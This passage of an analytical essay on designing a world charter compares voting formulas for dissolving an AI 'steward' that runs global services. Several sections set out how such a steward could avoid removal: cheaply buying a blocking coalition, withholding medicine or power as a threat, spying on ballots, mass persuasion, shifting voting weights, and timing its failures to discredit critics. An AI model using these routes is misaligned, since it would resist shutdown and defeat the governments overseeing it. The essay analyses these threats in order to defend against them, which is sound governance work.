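Aid from UN agencies rose by 53 per cent in the busiest years but by only 8 per cent on average, and the average rise could be due to chance. The effect seems to come from UNICEF, the children's agency, over which the United States has long had great influence. *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, which adds voting records for 1960 to 2015, argues that the United States rewards countries directly when the American public approves of them and through bodies such as the IMF when it does not. A steward could likewise route favours through agencies that appeared unconnected to it.

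Kuziemko and Werker measured payments, so their results don't prove that any vote changed. The results do show that formal power is a poor guide to who gets paid. Kuziemko and Werker cite a calculation that gives each elected member less than 0.2 per cent of the power on the Shapley-Shubik index, and each permanent member 19.6 per cent. Even so, no resolution can pass without the support of at least four elected members.

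Threats as well as gifts can influence votes. The United States cut aid to Yemen after Yemen refused to support the use of force against Iraq. An AI steward that allocated medicine or electricity could give or withhold far more than any aid ministry, and it could present either as routine policy.

### Buying a vote for almost nothing

Bribing a committee can cost much less than the harm its members suffer. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) illustrates this with three neighbours who own a green space and decide by majority vote whether to sell it. A developer offers a very low price, and selling would leave each neighbour worse off by L. The developer promises each of them a penny for voting yes, plus L if that vote is decisive.

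Each neighbour is then better off voting yes, whatever the other two do. If the other two both vote no, the sale fails anyway, and if both vote yes, it goes ahead anyway, so in either case a yes vote earns a penny. If they split, a yes vote causes the sale, but the developer pays L in compensation plus the penny. All three therefore vote yes. Since no single vote is decisive, the developer owes no compensation and gets the land for three pence.

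The trick works for a committee of any size and any threshold short of unanimity. A steward could use it in reverse to block a motion. Suppose dissolution needs 129 of 193 votes. The steward promises each government a small favour for voting no, plus full compensation for the harm of keeping the steward if that government's vote proves decisive. Once 66 governments accept, one more than a blocking coalition needs, no single vote is decisive and the steward owes only the small favours. The promise of compensation is credible in one respect, since it falls due only if the steward survives and can still pay.

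Dal Bó's result depends on strong assumptions. The buyer must see how everyone voted, make believable promises and face no rival buyer. The voters must care only about money and the outcome, and must have no means of binding one another. Relaxing these assumptions raises the price. If the buyer can offer only a flat payment for each vote, or for the result, it has to compensate a bare majority in full. If voters first sign an enforceable contract that requires those who side with the buyer to pay those who do not, they can raise the price as high as they like. States could write such penalties into a charter, but collecting them from a government the steward protects might be difficult.

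A secret ballot also prevents payment for decisive votes. Dal Bó finds that secrecy is best when members care mainly about the outcome, while public votes are safe when members face heavy punishment at home for voting badly. In his three-member case, that punishment has to be at least twice the harm of the bad decision. The harm from a failed steward could be enormous, which favours secrecy. But he notes that if the buyer can spy on the ballot, publishing the votes is better, because the public then knows as much as the buyer. A steward that ran the communications network could well spy on the ballot, so governments might need to vote on paper, in a room it could not observe.

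He also considers letting members switch to unanimity before a vote when they suspect bribery. If any one member can make the switch, the buyer can no longer impose a decision that does more harm than good. The equivalent rule in an override vote would let any state that suspects bribery require unanimity to keep the steward, so that state could end the steward's role alone.

*Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on payments for decisive votes. In its model, the cheapest method is to publicly offer small bribes to a large majority, whose members accept because the measure will pass regardless. Larger committees, public voting and voting in sequence make this cheaper, so an assembly of 193 states is not safe from bribery just because it is large. Demanding majorities and diverse members make it more expensive. A steward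 trying to survive faces a demanding majority when it needs many votes to stay, as it does if dissolution has a low threshold or its role lapses unless renewed.

### AI persuasion

A steward may not need to pay anyone to influence the vote. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human persuader or an AI without being told which, and then rated the proposal again.

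The AI systems moved opinion further than every group of humans they faced, by 8.2 points over ordinary online workers, 4.6 over elite competitive debaters and 5.9 over professional canvassers. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

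In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased donations by 21.3 per cent of the bonus, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased them by 6.6 per cent.

Speed explains much of the AI's advantage over the human debaters. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while they wrote 54 in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how far opinion moved, whether or not the claims were true. Participants barely noticed which persuaders were inaccurate.

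In September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect on attitudes was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about issues in which they had little at stake, and a foreign minister with advisers might be harder to persuade. But none of the systems was a superintelligence, and a steward could talk to the same officials every day for years. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or add to the effect.

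A charter could use both findings. It could limit the steward's defence to one document of fixed length, to remove its advantage in volume, and forbid it to discuss the motion with officials or the public until the vote. A waiting period of several months would let earlier persuasion fade, but a failed steward would stay in power during the wait. Persuasion is also a problem for the jury theorem, since one system talking to every voter would give them all the same errors.

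### Which blocking coalition is cheapest?

The cheapest coalition that could block a vote against the AI depends on whether the AI has to please whole populations or only their governments. Suppose first that it must give every person in a country an extra $1,000 a year to secure that country's vote. Under the Security Council's rules, it could buy France's veto for about $66 billion a year. Under the General Assembly's two-thirds rule, it could buy the votes of the 65 smallest states for $78 billion a year, although $1,000 would matter less to people in Qatar than to people in Eritrea. If votes were proportional to population and the threshold were again two-thirds, every blocking coalition would include a third of humanity and cost nearly $2.8 trillion a year.

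The order of the formulas changes if the steward only has to satisfy rulers. To block a vote, it would then need 65 governments under equal votes, but only India and China under population weights. Under the IMF's weights, it would need six governments if the threshold were 58 per cent and one if it were 85 per cent.

Square-root weights with a threshold near 56 per cent do fairly well on both measures. By a rough count, a blocking coalition needs either about thirty of the largest states or around 150 small ones with well over a billion people between them. A double majority is only as hard to block as the easier of its two counts.

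These comparisons assume that the steward pays each member of the coalition in full. If it could pay only for decisive votes, as in Dal Bó's example, 66 small governments might cost less than two large ones. Neither India nor China could block alone, so each would be decisive and could demand full payment unless the steward also recruited about six more large states. How much a formula protects the states therefore depends on the ballot as well as the weights.

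### Weights the steward could alter

A steward could increase the voting weight of governments that already support it, rather than win over others. It could do this through artificial population growth if votes are weighted by population, or through ordinary economic policy, possibly without intending to, if they are weighted by economic size.

Suppose votes follow GDP, dissolution needs two-thirds, and the steward's supporters produce 30 per cent of world output. If their economies grew by 4 per cent a year and everyone else's by 3, they would pass the one-third they need to block dissolution after about sixteen years. If the steward raised their growth to 8 per cent, they would pass it in a little over three years. Nobody would have to take a bribe, and people in the favoured countries would be better off, so it would be hard to prove that the steward had done anything wrong.

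The IMF's formula could be manipulated more quickly, because GDP at market exchange rates makes up 30 per cent of it. If a country's currency rose by 20 per cent, its calculated share would rise by about 6 per cent, with no change in what it produced. The formula also gives a country a larger share if its foreign receipts are more variable, so a steward with influence over capital flows could raise a friendly country's share by making those receipts less stable.

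At the IMF, these changes would not alter anyone's votes until members agreed on new quotas, so a steward could not quickly turn growth into votes. Founders who wanted automatic updates could base them on averages over many years, which would slow the manipulation but not prevent it.

Competence weights would be even easier to alter. The obvious way to measure each government's competence would be to score its forecasts of the steward's performance, and Rost points out that a superintelligence could anticipate and shape the measures by which people judge it. It could meet the targets its supporters predicted it would meet and delay the failures its critics had forecast. The critics would then look like poor judges and lose votes just before the failures began.

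## The same override vote under each formula

A single motion, to dissolve the steward, shows how far the formulas differ when the same governments vote the same way under all of them. There are four line-ups:

- Only the United States votes against.
- Only China, India and Russia vote against.
- Only the 65 least populous UN members, from Tuvalu up to Eritrea, vote against.
- Only the 38 members of the OECD vote in favour, and everyone else votes against.

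In every case, each government votes yes or no, and the steward stays if the motion fails. Population shares are Worldometer's country figures divided by the total of 8,300.7 million in *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute INED based on UN projections. IMF votes come from Petróczy. Cuba, North Korea and Monaco have no IMF vote. Kosovo has one but no UN seat, and is assumed to side with most other states. According to the IMF, a member's votes on certain matters also depend on its use of the fund's money, but these calculations ignore that.

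The EU rule, applied to 193 states, requires the support of 107 of them, with 65 per cent of the total population. A motion also passes on the count of states alone if fewer than four oppose it. The Security Council would treat dissolution as a substantive decision, and the 65 smallest states would hold no more than six of its ten elected seats. Hudson's proposed binding triad requires two-thirds of states, population and UN budget shares. Percentages show the share in favour, and an asterisk marks a result within one point of the threshold.

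| Rule | Only the US against | China, India and Russia against | 65 smallest against | Only the OECD in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, two-thirds | passes, 99.5% | passes, 98.4% | fails, 66.3%* | fails, 19.7% |
| Population, 65% | passes, 95.8% | fails, 63.5% | passes, 99.1% | fails, 17.0% |
| IMF votes, 50% | passes, 83.5% | passes, 88.7% | passes, 96.2% | passes, 62.9% |
| IMF votes, 85% | fails, 83.5% | passes, 88.7% | passes, 96.2% | fails, 62.9% |
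| EU rule without the four-state clause | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| EU rule with the clause | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Security Council | fails | fails | passes | fails |
| Binding triad | passes | fails | fails* | fails |

No line-up produces the same result under every rule. A unanimity rule would defeat all four motions. Forethought reports that about 35 per cent of 266 international organisations used such a rule after the Second World War.

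### One government against the rest

The United States pays 22 per cent of the UN budget, which is not enough to block the triad because the other members' 78 per cent is well above two-thirds. Its share of IMF votes is smaller, but it can block a motion that needs 85 per cent. The motion falls 1.5 points short, so a threshold of 83 per cent would reverse the result. In the Security Council, the United States uses its veto.

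Under six of the eight rules, the vote to dissolve the steward would pass over American objections, but that might not end the steward's role. If most of its computers were in the United States, the other 192 governments would have the right to shut it down but no way to reach the machines.

### Three governments with a third of humanity

China, India and Russia have 36.5 per cent of the world's people and 11.3 per cent of IMF votes. Under the IMF's highest threshold, the rest of the world could overrule these three but not the United States, which has about a ninth of their combined population. The motion fails in the Security Council, where China and Russia hold vetoes.

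The override also fails under the 65 per cent population rule, by 1.5 points. Whether India and China could block it without Russia depends on how officials count population. The two countries have 34.8 per cent of all people, slightly too few to block. A charter might count only people in UN member states, which would exclude about 45 million people in places such as Taiwan and Puerto Rico and give the two countries almost exactly 35 per cent. Worldometer lists Hong Kong and Macao separately from China. If their 8.1 million people were also counted with China, the pair would have 35.07 per cent, enough to block without Russia.

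Only three governments oppose the motion, so the four-state clause lets it pass under the EU rule. If Nauru, with 12,101 people, joined them, the clause would no longer apply and the motion would fail on population. A steward with three large allies would need only one more, of any size, to block the motion.

The table uses the EU's 55 per cent threshold for states. Proposals that do not come from the Commission need 72 per cent, which would be 139 of 193 states. The motion opposed by the 65 smallest states would then fail, with only 128 in favour. On a literal reading, the four-state clause would not apply, so China, India and Russia could also block a motion with their combined population. Of the four motions, only the one that the United States alone opposed would pass.

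### Sixty-five small states

Equal votes produce the closest result in the table. With 128 votes in favour and 65 against, the motion is one vote short of the 129 it needs. If one of the 65 opposing states stayed away or had lost its vote over unpaid contributions, the motion would have 128 of 192 votes, exactly two-thirds, and the steward would be removed.

The vote also fails under the triad, because the triad includes the same count of states. The 65 objecting states barely affect its other two counts, because they have 0.94 per cent of the world's people and most of them pay very little towards the UN. Under the IMF's weights they have 3.8 per cent of the votes, about four times their share of world population but far below the 15 per cent they would need to block the override.

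### The OECD alone

The OECD's members are 38 of the 193 states and have 17 per cent of the world's population, but they hold 62.9 per cent of IMF votes. That is enough to pass an override at a threshold of 50 per cent, or at 58 per cent, the threshold that best matches voting power to voting weight, but not at 70. Without the United States, the other 37 would have 46.4 per cent, too few for any of these thresholds. New OECD members, even one as large as Brazil, would not change any result in the column.

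Here a minority removes a steward that governments representing 83 per cent of humanity want to keep. The 155 outvoted governments would have good reason to ignore the decision.

Under the triad, the motion fails on the counts of both states and population. By a rough estimate, the OECD's members are assessed for two-thirds of the UN budget, so the count by contributions is too close to call, but the motion fails either way.

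Rapkin and Strand (2006), whose work Petróczy reviews, proposed a double majority for the IMF, requiring a majority of members as well as a majority of weighted votes. The OECD's motion would fail that test because the OECD has only 38 of the 191 members. The other three motions would pass, so on these line-ups the double majority gives the same results as the EU rule with its four-state clause. Under both rules, the rich countries could not remove the steward alone, and none of the three small groups of objectors could keep it in place.

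The four line-ups are the simplest possible, and a real vote would split governments less cleanly. The results also depend on the default. If the steward's role lapsed unless states renewed it under the same rule, the opponents of dissolution in the first three line-ups would be too few to renew it under any of the eight rules, so its role would end.

### How few people can decide

The next table gives the extremes for each rule. The IMF figures are approximate and come from adding up members in order of votes per person.

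| Rule | Who can block alone | Fewest states that can block | Smallest share of humanity that can pass | Smallest share of humanity that can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, two-thirds | nobody | 65 | 8.8% | 0.94% |
| Population, 65% | nobody | 3 | 65% | just over 35% |
| IMF votes, 50% | nobody | 9 | about 10% | about 10% |
| IMF votes, 85% | United States | 1 | about 34% | about 2% |
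| EU rule without the four-state clause | nobody | 3 | 65% | 2.4% |
| EU rule with the clause | nobody | 4 | about 61% | 2.4% |
| Security Council | five permanent members | 1 | 24.6% | 0.8% (France) |
| Binding triad | nobody | 2 | 67% | 0.94% |

A motion can win a simple majority of IMF votes with the support of countries with about 10 per cent of the world's population, hardly more than it needs in the General Assembly. The IMF coalition would contain the United States, the large western European countries, Canada, Saudi Arabia and several dozen small states, while the Assembly coalition would contain the 129 smallest states.

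Under the 85 per cent threshold, a motion could pass even if countries with 65 per cent of the world's people opposed it. Forty countries, including China, India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria, have that share of the population but just under 15 per cent of the votes. France and several dozen small, mostly rich countries could block the same motion with about 2 per cent of the world's people.

In the Security Council, seven very small elected members could block with fewer people than France has.

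Population weights are the only rule in the table that requires a large share of humanity both to pass a motion and to block one. But three governments are enough to reach the blocking share, compared with 65 under equal votes. Adding the EU's requirement for a minimum share of states does not solve this problem, because it only creates another way to block a motion. It would let 87 small states with 2.4 per cent of the world's people block one, or 55 states with about 0.6 per cent under the 72 per cent version.

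### Who can change the weights

These results will change over time, and who controls the changes depends on the formula. Under population weighting, the weights change without a vote. At Worldometer's growth rates, the combined population of China, India and Russia grows about 0.3 per cent a year, while the world's grows a little over 0.8 per cent. The three countries' combined share would fall below 35 per cent in about eight years, and the motion they now block would then pass. If the founders fixed the weights at the start, as Forethought recommends, the three would keep their blocking share however small their part of the world's population became.

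The IMF's weights change only when members with 85 per cent of the votes agree. The next review is due in 2028. Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, call it the first chance since 2010 to alter vote shares significantly. They expect people to see the outcome as illegitimate if the formula and the vote shares, especially China's and India's, stay the same. They also report that the United States and Japan are reluctant to give China a much larger role.

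The 2028 review could reverse one result in the table by letting China, India and Russia together block a motion that needs 85 per cent. They would need another 3.7 points, which they would have if China's share rose from 6.1 to about 9.8 per cent. If the other members gave up those votes in proportion to their size, the United States would still have about 15.8 per cent. Either the United States alone or the three governments together could then block the removal of a failed steward. This fairer distribution of votes would make the steward harder to remove unless members also lowered the threshold.

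Lowering the threshold would mean amending the IMF's treaty. According to an IMF brief on the 2008 reform, an amendment needs the support of three-fifths of the members as well as 85 per cent of the votes. With 191 members, any 77 can therefore block an amendment, and the 77 with the fewest votes hold less than 4 per cent of the total. This gives small states a protection against rule changes that they lack in ordinary votes. A charter could copy this requirement to stop large states from taking away small states' votes, but this would also make a bad formula harder to repair.

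The states that contribute least can set the weights in the triad's third count, because the UN General Assembly decides how much each member owes and every state has one vote there. The resolution for 2025 to 2027 caps any member's assessment at 22 per cent of the budget and reduces the assessments of countries with low income per person. That cap, not the triad itself, prevents the United States from blocking an override alone. If the Assembly raised the cap above a third, the largest payer could acquire an unintended veto.

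The count would also depend on whether votes were weighted by money owed or money paid. By 1 October 2026, 143 of the 193 members had paid that year's regular budget assessments in full, according to the United Nations (2026). China owes 20 per cent, India owes roughly 1 per cent, and Russia owes 2.094 per cent at the rates that the United Nations (2026) applied to a peacekeeping mission this year. If the United States paid nothing and everyone else paid in full, these three countries' share of the money would rise from about 23 to about 30 per cent. They would then be close to blocking the vote on contributions as well as on people.

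In the General Assembly and the Security Council, any permanent member can block changes to the weights and the admission of new voters.

### What each bargain bought

Small states joined the UN because they received equal votes, and the great powers joined because they received a veto. The United States contributed money to the IMF because votes there were weighted by economic size. The EU's double majority secured the consent of its largest members while still protecting the rest.

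These concessions explain much of the first table. Both rules that let the United States save the steward by itself come from bargains made to secure its participation. The IMF's 50 per cent rule comes from one of the same bargains and gives the United States no veto, but it governs ordinary lending decisions, which members evidently considered safe to leave to a majority.

Everyone would see a vote to dissolve a steward as exceptional. Forethought finds that the strictest voting rules usually apply to money, security and amendments, and a steward that ran power grids or allocated food would affect at least money and security. Powerful governments would probably ask for something like the 85 per cent rule or a veto.

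No world body has adopted the binding triad or pure population weights, so neither formula reflects a negotiated bargain. Both would appeal to China and India. To block a motion, the United States would need one partner under the triad and several under population weights, so the founders would have to offer it something else in return for joining.
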